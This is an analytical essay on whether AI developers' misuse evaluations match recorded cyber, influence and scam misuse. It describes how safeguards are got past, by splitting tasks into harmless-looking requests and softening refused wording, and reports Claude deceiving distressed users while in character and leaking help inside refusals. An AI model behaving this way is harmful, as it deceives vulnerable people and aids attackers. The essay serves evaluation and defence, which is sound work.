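The test is older than any of the models in the table. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, already had a separate section on malicious use of Claude Code. In April, Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of the malicious requests but completed only 92.8% of the non-malicious ones. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate work. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, helped with permitted tasks at the highest rate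 of the models compared and refused malicious ones at the lowest rate.

Most of this movement looks like a trade-off between caution and usefulness, with no sign that it was a response to particular cases. The trade-off isn't strict, since Mythos 5 refused as often as Sonnet 5 but completed more of the permitted requests.

The forbidden requests match ordinary misuse fairly well in subject matter, because malware development was among the most common things that users of the 832 banned accounts sought. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests on each subject, so malware could account for two thirds of them, as it did among the banned accounts, or for only a handful.

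A related test gives a model 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer through its screen or command line. Some involve surveillance and collecting data without permission, which is closer to what many banned users did after a break-in. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks, the highest rate of any model, and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. But Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the four models on the Claude Code test, so which model would suit an attacker best depends on how the attacker uses it.

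### An attacker that adapts

Anthropic imitates a person who keeps trying after a refusal by having a helpful-only model try to misuse a model with its safeguards on. The attacking model can make up to 400 calls, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach. Each task takes place in a sealed computer environment and has a concrete goal. A program checks whether the attacker achieved it, so alarming but useless code doesn't count as a success.

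The tasks fall into five categories, most of which have clear parallels in recorded misuse:

| Category | Nearest recorded misuse |
|---|---|
| Ransomware | Ransomware that a criminal developed with Claude, reported in August 2025 |
| Large-scale data theft | The ShinyHunters affiliates' thefts |
| Exploiting known software flaws | The automated attacks that Google reported in November 2026 |
| Command and control | Tools built by some of the 832 banned accounts |
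| Self-replication | No close match among the common techniques in the study of those accounts |

Anthropic's August 2025 collection described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and extort them, as well as the ransomware developer. Anthropic doesn't connect the ransomware and data theft tasks in its September 2026 card to either case, and the cases may not have led to them. Ransomware had been notorious since at least WannaCry in 2017, so a tester would hardly have needed a threat report to think of it.

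A case of misuse could influence a test indirectly, by first influencing what Anthropic blocks. The safeguards that Guru and colleagues link to their findings block mass data theft as well as ransomware development, and the automated attacker tests whether safeguards of this kind hold. This link is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the categories.

The stated reason for the latest changes to the tasks was tighter containment around the test, which had broken two of them, and not new misuse. Anthropic removed those two and added seven others to make up for the loss. It also replaced the grader that looks for cheating and settled on eight runs per model. Fable 5.1 proved about as robust as Fable 5.

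The categories leave out some of what the highest-risk users did. Guru and colleagues found that several techniques were three to five times as common among these users as among the rest, including using valid accounts, extracting stored passwords and logging in to other machines remotely. No category specifically covers stolen credentials or movement through a network, though individual tasks might involve them. The omission matters because one of the ShinyHunters cases began with a single stolen credential.

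Outside companies also tested Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker trained partly on real attack techniques that people submitted to its public contests. In 24 scenarios with vulnerable code, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws, which Anthropic permits, but not to produce a working exploit. In a separate set of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, the attacker got useful information on two, both dual-use. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

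### Exploit benchmarks and ordinary misuse

Anthropic's capability evaluations look quite different from its safeguard evaluations. All four capability evaluations in the September card measure how well a model can exploit software flaws, and Anthropic ran them on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

| Benchmark | Task | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | Gained full ability to run its own code in 222 of 410 runs |
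| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in open-source software without being told where they are | Top score on 17 targets (Mythos 5: 13; Opus 5: 4) |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into exploits | 245 full exploits in 250 runs (Mythos 5: 221; Opus 5: 131) |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | More successful exploits than Mythos 5 |

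The improvement is mainly in writing exploits. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 made some progress in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5, so it was no better at finding flaws. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an exploit can do, and other protections that a real attacker would have to defeat. The result therefore does not mean that Mythos 5.1 could break into almost any Firefox user's computer.

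This is a narrow selection compared with the misuse recorded in the study of banned accounts. Those users mostly wanted help with malware, concealment and collecting data, and the card has no capability benchmark for any of these. Defence evasion alone made up more of the recorded activity than exfiltration, final damage, privilege escalation and lateral movement combined (8.7%).

Anthropic may have left a gap in its tests. Its safeguard tests check whether a model will refuse to write malware, not how good the malware would be. If a new model made malicious code much harder to detect, that might harm ordinary victims more than an ability to exploit browsers would, and these four benchmarks would not measure it. Rodriguez and colleagues' view that earlier tests neglected evasion gives this interpretation some support.

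Alternatively, Anthropic may be deliberately looking ahead. Guru and colleagues present their study as evidence of how people misuse models already on general release, and Mythos Preview as a sign of where abilities are heading. In a discussion of exploit benchmarks, Anthropic says it expects the expertise needed to develop exploits to "drop significantly" as models of that class become more widely available. The banned accounts can't show how many people would use an ability that models lacked at the time.

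Saturation could also be a problem for tests of common misuse, if existing models can already write routine malware. Anthropic has dropped another benchmark, CyberGym, because models had saturated it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, several benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, so they could hide Mythos Preview's large lead in developing exploits. ExploitBench and ExploitGym helped to reveal that lead.

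Google's later findings suggest that looking ahead was sensible. ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model has to build an attack on the flaw. In November 2026, Google reported that an attacker had automated a similar use of software updates with "exploit_agent", though against different targets. Anthropic had published its ExploitBench results more than two months earlier, so testers were already measuring an important part of the method.

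This is a good reason to test exploits, but a weaker reason to test little else. Testers could also look ahead with a harder test of concealment. For instance, they could measure whether a model's malware gets past current security software, and update that software as it improves.

### From an exploit to an operation

Anthropic sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run an operation entirely by itself, develop new means of attack and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but acknowledged that the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

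By that definition, most of the cyber operations Anthropic described in September 2026 would also belong in Tier 1, because people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The definition of Tier 2 describes more automation than GTG-1002 had, which fits the direction of recorded misuse well.

The benchmarks cover only part of what the definition requires. A model can get a perfect score on all four without showing that it can study an organisation, move through its network, stay hidden and find the data worth stealing. A model that is mediocre at writing exploits might still run a damaging operation with stolen passwords. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is completing more tasks autonomously, but its published scores don't show how far it could get through such an operation.

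Google's 13 harder challenges, none of which Gemini 3 Pro completed, come closer because they simulate full attacks. Among the tests already described, OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's automated attacker is its set of jailbreaks developed against earlier GPT models. These help check that old attacks no longer work, but because they are prepared in advance, they can't adapt to the new model's answers as Anthropic's attacker does.

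The companies also have some tests in common. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all worked on ExploitGym with a team led from the University of California, Berkeley. If the developers ran it under the same conditions, outsiders could compare their models' ability to write exploits, but not their ability to run a cyber operation.

To test whether a model can hack into realistic systems, testers need larger simulated environments. Epoch AI draws on several benchmarks, including the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), Irregular's CyScenarioBench, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. It concludes that current frontier models can find vulnerabilities in real code and use them to hack into realistic systems.

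Since the September card, Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards. They came out on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new card still treats cyber and agentic safety separately, according to Mowshowitz's part-by-part review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Misuse divided among harmless-looking requests

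Threat reports helped motivate one set of tests outside the companies. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for misuse in which no single request looks harmful. It cites reports by Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that attackers work this way. In one example, reported by OpenAI, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. A request for a cover letter or for help with an interview question looks ordinary, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone considers the requests together.

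Brown and colleagues thought that existing tests couldn't measure this threat. Some contained harmful questions so easy that a weak, freely available model could answer them, so they couldn't show how much extra help a stronger model gives. Others contained difficult questions that weren't harmful enough for models to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set, so it was useless for testing safeguards.

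The researchers looked for questions that a weak model got wrong, a model with good safeguards refused, and a capable model without those safeguards could answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing set to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. Several capable models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these. Models with good safeguards refused 1,227 of the remaining questions, and only 50 biology questions were also hard enough that weak models got them wrong. The researchers made a smaller contribution on cybersecurity by adding some questions.

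They measure uplift against a weak, unprotected model:

uplift = success rate using the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone

The table shows the percentage of biology questions the attacker answered correctly. For jailbreaks and divided requests, it gives the best result among the versions the researchers tried.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided requests |
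|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the requests made the biggest difference with GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best. A developer that tested only jailbreaks would have badly overestimated how well GPT-5 was protected. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered many of the questions when asked directly, so an attacker had no need to divide them.

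The scores for direct questions are a misleading baseline for measuring uplift. The questions are multiple choice, and with four options, guessing would get about 25% right. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused nearly everything. Dividing the requests gained the attacker 49 percentage points over that score, but about 26 points over a weak model that guesses. The smaller figure is closer to what Brown and colleagues mean by uplift. The results also come from 50 biology questions, and a multiple-choice answer is much easier to score than a working cyberattack.

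Trajectory Labs, an outside tester for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. Anthropic found that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing their overall aim. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts each time. The safeguards blocked the testers when they stated their aim.

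Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, but doesn't report testing this. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the testers little or no uplift. Testers could check this using the comparison in Brown and colleagues' formula, by giving a weaker model the same four tasks and the same amount of human help, and measuring how often it succeeded without Fable 5.1.

A safeguard that assesses each request separately will not work well against this kind of misuse, because blocking every innocent-looking part would also block a lot of legitimate work. Brown and colleagues propose defences that assess a user's past requests together and block the user if the pattern suggests misuse. They found these promising, though an attacker can try to avoid them by changing accounts. In the Trajectory Labs sessions, some of the most revealing work was also done on another model, so a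 monitor covering only Fable 5.1 would have missed it.

The Claude Code test scores each request separately, and a model does well by refusing the malicious ones. Testing a monitor meant to catch misuse divided across many requests requires a different measure. Testers would need to run a whole series of requests through one account, mixed with ordinary work, and record whether the monitor detected the misuse and how much the attacker had obtained by then. They would also need to simulate security professionals, whose legitimate requests can look much the same, and record how many of them the monitor wrongly blocked.

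## Tests for influence operations and scams

Influence operations and scams consist largely of text that would be harmless in other circumstances. A request for ransomware is suspicious whoever makes it, but a request for 50 short posts about electricity prices could come from a campaigner, an advertiser or someone pretending to be 50 citizens. Testers therefore learn little about this kind of misuse by checking whether a model refuses particular wording.

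### What influence operators wanted from AI

In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran one of them for paying clients. It used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake local news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The agency also ran more than 250 fake accounts on X to comment on the articles, but few real readers seem to have responded.

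A technology company in Istanbul used Claude more for engineering. The company built a platform for profiling voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies and managing about 1,000 fake accounts, and sold it to political customers. Claude also rewrote articles for a fake news outlet and worked on dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician. Claude refused some requests, and the operators then proposed milder wording and carried on.

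An operator in Kenya needed much less. This person chose the messages in advance and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 posts that looked like spontaneous opinions, some praising a minister and others predicting that the opposition would break apart. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

In a fourth case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to talk to targets directly. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise an AI was involved.

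ChatGPT did less in the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which OpenAI reported in February 2026, than in any of the other cases. It only polished a status report. Across the five cases, AI wrote propaganda, built software, impersonated someone and helped with office paperwork. A test of how well a model writes propaganda would cover only the first of these uses.

Most of the content in Anthropic's nine cases attracted little genuine attention. The widest real audiences came through state media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast Russian-directed material every day. Rodriguez and colleagues' idea of a bottleneck helps explain which capabilities matter. If operators can already produce more posts than anyone reads, a model that writes faster helps them little, but one that wins real followers or gains people's trust could help them a lot.

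### Running a simulated campaign

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a test of whether a model can run a whole influence campaign by itself, and first reported results for Claude Mythos Preview. A helpful-only version of the model gets tools to use simulated social media platforms, where moderators and opponents try to stop it. In one scenario, it must discourage people from voting for a particular candidate by faking a grassroots movement. In the other, it must find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with messages suited to each group's culture. Anthropic scored each scenario on 70 success criteria and reported the average share that each model met.

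| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria in the first scenario and 29 in the second. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't effectively manage a network of false identities or coordinate its posts without help. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions. The fully trained models scored close to zero because they generally refused to start.

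The share of criteria a campaign meets is only a rough measure of its danger. A campaign could meet 60% of them and fail because the platform banned its accounts in the first week, or meet 40% and do real damage because a person handled the rest. The Istanbul company's platform is an example of the second case. Claude didn't have to run that whole operation, because it could help build the software people used to run it. The simulation supplies tools for creating accounts and tracking results, so it doesn't measure how well a model can build them.

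Anthropic revised the method in July, when it released Opus 5. Each scenario now has three levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of false identities, the platforms involved and the length of the campaign. The model makes eight attempts at each level, and Anthropic reports the median score at the hardest level, out of 32. These were the results in September:

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
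|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored 92% and 89% of the maximum. Because the scoring changed, the difference between Mythos Preview's 59.5% and the 92% doesn't measure how much models improved between April and September. The comparison with Mythos 5 is sounder because both models were tested on the new version. Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in each scenario.

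Anthropic uses the results to place models in two tiers of risk for "harmful manipulation". A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, choosing its targets systematically. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

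Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2. The company still classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and Claude, not real people, played the targets.

The second reason would have applied even to a score of 32 out of 32, which would not have shown that the model could manipulate people. The test could therefore never have confirmed that a model had reached Tier 2. It could only provide evidence that a model had not, as it did for Mythos Preview in April, and it can no longer do that now that a model can do nearly everything in the simulation. A harder simulation would fix the saturation, but Anthropic would still need evidence from people to learn whether a model can manipulate them.

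Anthropic doesn't connect either scenario to a recorded operation. Fake grassroots movements and divisive messages are common in the cases it has published, but both were familiar long before language models existed.

### Election prompts and longer conversations

Two other kinds of test measure whether the model will help when its training is intact. The simpler kind consists of 300 forbidden and 300 permitted requests about elections, which Anthropic based on patterns in real usage. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the forbidden requests include attempts to generate election misinformation, and the permitted ones include requests for campaign material and resources for civic groups.

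The test was easy from the start. In April, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all prompts and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In September, Mythos 5.1 refused none of the permitted requests and handled 99.67% of the forbidden ones safely (one failure in 300).

Models do worse when the user can keep talking. In July, Anthropic added a test that uses whole conversations about elections. Its policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Anthropic reported these results in September for models without the extra instructions they receive on claude.ai:

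| Model | Forbidden election requests handled safely | Election conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 93% |

The margins of error for the conversations are between four and six percentage points, so the test doesn't show that any of these models is better than the others. It does show that a nearly perfect score on single requests is a poor guide to how a model behaves over a conversation. In one exchange, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of political supporters with made-up identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described how someone could put such a list together, which a grader looking only for the finished list would have missed.

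In September, Anthropic replaced its conversation test for influence operations. The new test has 16 scenarios, each producing ten conversations. The simulated user reveals the deception gradually, and many of the tasks look like routine office work, such as debugging code, categorizing posts or editing text. The grader now counts partial help towards a harmful result as harmful.

These scenarios resemble recorded misuse more closely than the campaign simulation does. One involves creating networks of invented citizens, as the Istanbul company did. Another involves adapting a government's message for a new audience, which was the main task in the Russian state-media cases. A third involves profiling dissidents and activists, which several surveillance operators in the September threat report wanted Claude to do. The mundane tasks also match how the operators worked.

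Anthropic published the new test on 1 September, after its investigators had spent months on these cases, so the investigations quite likely influenced the scenarios. But this is an inference from timing and resemblance. Anthropic says only that the new test covers a wider range of behaviour than the old one, including less obvious manipulation.

Anthropic's experts also read the conversations. In one, Mythos 5.1 helped with the ordinary messages for a social media campaign but refused to produce a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity for the accounts. Stopping there is sensible if the user is a real campaigner, but the messages were the main help Claude could give someone like the Kenyan operator. The experts also found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The Istanbul company's operators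 were looking for that second weakness when they softened their requests.

### How scammers use AI

The scams OpenAI has reported also depend on ordinary-looking text. In one, scammers targeted Indonesian men with fake romances. In others, fake lawyers promised to recover lost money, and applicants used false identities to get remote jobs. In each case, people ran the fraud and used ChatGPT to write or improve what they sent.

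The Chinese dating-app studio automated much more. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for its invented people in two weeks, an average of up to 94 for each of the 25,000 or more users. Users had a limited allowance of messages and paid for more. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio hired for things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. Testers can therefore check whether a model changes its behavior when its reasoning identifies that it is deceiving a vulnerable person.

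For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) looked beyond AI companies' records and interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the job. The rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

These operations practise romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks or months building a relationship and then persuades the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. The researchers divide it into three stages. In the "hook", workers contact large numbers of strangers and pick out those who seem wealthy and receptive. In the "line", they win the victim's trust through daily messages. In the "sinker", senior staff take over and extract the money.

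From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers mostly used it to improve their tone, translate messages and draft replies based on the conversation so far. A minority described early attempts at automation, such as one worker using a model to handle several victims at once. Nobody reported that a model ran the whole trust-building stage. Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the result doesn't show that every scam operation uses ChatGPT. It is still good evidence that use was common, and it doesn't depend on an AI company having detected the misuse.

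In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The researchers take this as a sign of how much of the work a model could do. The share of costs it could save is probably much smaller, because this labour is cheap. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was that trafficked workers still cost less than using a model through a developer's API. Falling model prices could therefore change how scammers use AI even if models stopped improving.

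### An experiment on trust

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment with 22 volunteers to find out whether a model could do the trust-building itself. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, believing both were people. One was a person from a university who had six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and extra software to manage its memory and message timing. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic.

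On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app standing in for a fraudulent investment platform. About 46% of volunteers installed it for the AI and 18% for the human, or roughly ten people and four. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000 if volunteers trusted both partners equally).

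The result for the apps is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Every volunteer was paired with both the AI and the human, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, and a standard test gives p = 0.03. If nobody installed both, ten installed only the AI's app and four only the human's, and p rises to 0.18, which is poor evidence of a difference. The two partners also recommended different apps, and some people may have preferred the AI's productivity tool to the human's puzzle.

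The human partners had far less practice than professional scammers, and they took part as one of their duties at work. Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, so some of its advantage may come from being more attentive and available than a person with other things to do. A scammer would benefit from that too, but it is different from writing more persuasive messages. The experiment also doesn't show how well an AI can interest a stranger in the first place, because the researchers had told the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

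After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since some volunteers had been suspicious during the week but had accepted the agent's excuses. People may also notice the difference fairly easily once they have a reason to look for it, in which case a simple warning might protect them. The experiment did not include a group that was warned, so it can't show which explanation is right.

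Despite these limits, the experiment measured a model's effect on people who didn't know they were talking to an AI, which Anthropic's campaign simulation can't do. The definition of Tier 2 includes relationship building and trust exploitation. A developer could run a similar trial, ending with a harmless request, before releasing a model.

Comparing two models this way would take many more than the 22 people in this experiment. If an old model persuades 36% of people and a new one 46%, a developer would need about 375 people talking to each model, or 750 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A week of conversation is also shorter than a real scam, yet it takes up much of the time between releases, which for Anthropic was only three weeks in September 2026. A developer might do better to run such trials once or twice a year and use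 the results to check whether its simulated targets behave like people.

### Safeguards that see only friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues also tested two kinds of safeguard. First, they gave their agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model in several ways whether it was an AI, repeating each question 20 times. None of the models admitted it. These models are old now, but the weakness has persisted. The dating-app studio told Claude never to reveal that it was automated, and in April 2026 Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

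Second, the researchers tested three filters that developers can add to their products. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day romance-baiting conversations, and sets of the same size for two cruder scams and for ordinary chat. Specialists in this type of scam reviewed 40% of the romance-baiting conversations. The table shows how many conversations each filter flagged at least once.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
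|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Llama Guard caught most of the tax scams, which use threats and urgency. The researchers checked the flagged romance-baiting conversations and found that every flag was a mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter had classed an affectionate joke as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate for romance baiting at zero.

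The test shows that these conversations contain almost nothing that a filter judging one message at a time could use to identify a scam. It does not show that AI companies are unable to detect romance scams. OpenAI's and Google's filters look for abusive language and were never meant to find fraud, and all three filters are separate from the account-level investigations through which OpenAI found the scam in Cambodia. The conversations also stopped before anyone asked for money, so a filter that flagged them would have to recognise a scam from friendliness and a few mentions of wealth, and might flag plenty of real friendships as well.

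### Why system cards say less about scams

Anthropic's September system card has separate sections on influence campaigns and elections but none on scams. The company may still test for scams, since its general test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and its computer-use test includes tasks involving "scaled abuse", and either could include fraud. But the card doesn't describe a scam version of the campaign simulation, in which the model would be given a scammer's goal and a set of tools and scored on how far it got.

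One likely reason is that developers organise their most demanding tests around catastrophic risks. Anthropic listed cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the key areas in which outsiders had tested Mythos Preview. Fraud overlaps with harmful manipulation, but a scam usually harms one person at a time. The combined losses are still enormous. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

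Testers may also see little point in testing whether a model can write scam messages. Any recent model can write a warm, fluent message, so models would score near the maximum as soon as the test was introduced. That is a good reason not to test single messages, but it doesn't apply to keeping up a false identity for weeks or running thousands of relationships at once, where better models could still make a large difference.

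The right behavior for a model is also hard to define. Companion apps and role-play services are legitimate products, and they normally instruct the model to stay in character. A developer can write 61 requests for malware and similar tools that a coding agent should always refuse, but would struggle to write a similar set of friendly messages that a model should never send.

Limited language coverage is another gap in testing for both scams and influence operations. Anthropic's general test of harmful requests uses Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The scam workers used ChatGPT to reach victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, but the test includes only Arabic and French from that list. It also omits Indonesian and Bengali. One operator in Anthropic's report generated at least 1,500 false headlines in Bengali. Translation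 is one of the main uses these actors have for a model, so testing more languages would be a simple way to bring the tests closer to recorded misuse.

### Judging purpose, scale and effect

A better test would look at everything an account does. Testers could check whether a monitor can recognise purpose by building pairs of accounts that send almost the same messages for different reasons. One pair could be based on the Kenyan operator, who used the same template for both advertisements and political posts. The operator disguised even the advertisements as ordinary people's opinions, so the honest account in that pair would need to post openly promotional ones. Another pair could be a companion app that tells its users they are talking to an AI and one that claims they are talking to a person.

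The test would have to report both how often a monitor misses dishonest accounts and how often it flags honest ones, because honest accounts greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 companion apps are scams, and that the monitor catches 90% of the scams but wrongly flags 5% of the honest apps. It would flag 90 scams and 495 honest apps, so about 85% of its alerts would be wrong. That might be acceptable if an investigator reviewed every alert, but not if the system banned accounts automatically.

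Testers could run the same deception with one false identity, then ten, then 1,000, and record when the monitor reacts. Scale is often the best evidence of what an operator is doing. One person asking for help with a flirtatious message is unremarkable. An account that keeps up 4,700 romantic conversations clearly isn't looking for a partner, although it could be an honest role-play service. To measure the effect on people, testers would need volunteers, as in the trust experiment, and could limit those trials to the models and tactics that looked most dangerous in simulation.

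Gressel and colleagues suggest that monitors follow a conversation over time and look for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn towards money. This would work if the model handled the whole scam, but their interviews indicate that senior staff take over to extract the money, and they expect this to continue even as the earlier stages become automated. A fair test would therefore include scams in which the model's part ends before anyone mentions an investment. A monitor that relies on a request for money could do very well on complete conversations and still miss cases in which a person makes that request somewhere else.

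## How governments gather misuse intelligence and test with it

An AI company's record of a scam may end when a person takes over the conversation and asks for money. The police may know the rest, because they can take the victim's statement, trace the payment and search the suspect's phone. With a court order, they can also get records from several AI companies and combine them. An intelligence service may have information that never passes through a company's servers, such as which ministry ordered a propaganda campaign or what attack a group is still preparing.

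Officials can use this knowledge to advise testers on which attacks matter and whether a scenario is realistic, or write an unclassified account for testers to work from. If the details are too sensitive for either, a government can run the test itself in secret and give the developer only the result, though the developer may then struggle to fix any problems.

### Police advice and a British fraud test

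The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023. In February 2025 it gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, as the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* explains that staff work with the Home Office, police and national security partners to map how criminals might use AI. They test models before and after release and tell developers which criminal requests the models fail to refuse. They also look for signs of misuse in anonymised, openly available records of how people use AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

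*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the team's tests in some detail. The test measured how much 14 language models would help with romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. The researchers used incident databases to work out how real frauds vary, then chose three that were common and costly. Romance fraud costs people in the UK about £106 million a year.

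Police and policy experts confirmed that these were priority threats. They reviewed how the researchers divided a fraud into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and checked whether the prompts matched how real criminals work. They also helped write the scoring scales and scored some of the replies.

Each test is a fixed series of 12 prompts, two for each stage. The user states a criminal purpose in one version, and in the other asks for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 6 on two scales, one for whether a criminal could use the material as it stands and one for whether the information improves on a web search.

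| Replies | Usable material | Information |
|---|---|---|
| All models, scoring 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, scoring 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Models with their safety training stripped out, scoring 4 or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Mai and colleagues concluded that the models gave criminals little practical help. The overall figures are a bit more reassuring than they should be, because half of the prompts openly state a criminal purpose, which a real scammer has little reason to do. Using an innocent pretext instead raised the average score by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 for information, though scores mostly stayed low. The researchers also relied on experts to judge what a web search would find rather than running the searches, so they didn't measure uplift directly.

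The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the interviews by Gressel and colleagues, in which all 34 scam workers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day. Both findings could be right if scammers mainly want translation and better-written messages, and the prompts were mostly requests for other things. The Institute shares the prompts only with verified researchers, so most outsiders can't check this.

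This is still a documented case of police knowledge shaping a test, but the knowledge was general experience, and the researchers don't trace any prompt to a particular investigation. All 14 models were already available, so this wasn't a pre-deployment evaluation. The Institute could run the same prompts on an unreleased model, but it hasn't said whether it does.

### American testing and the intelligence agencies

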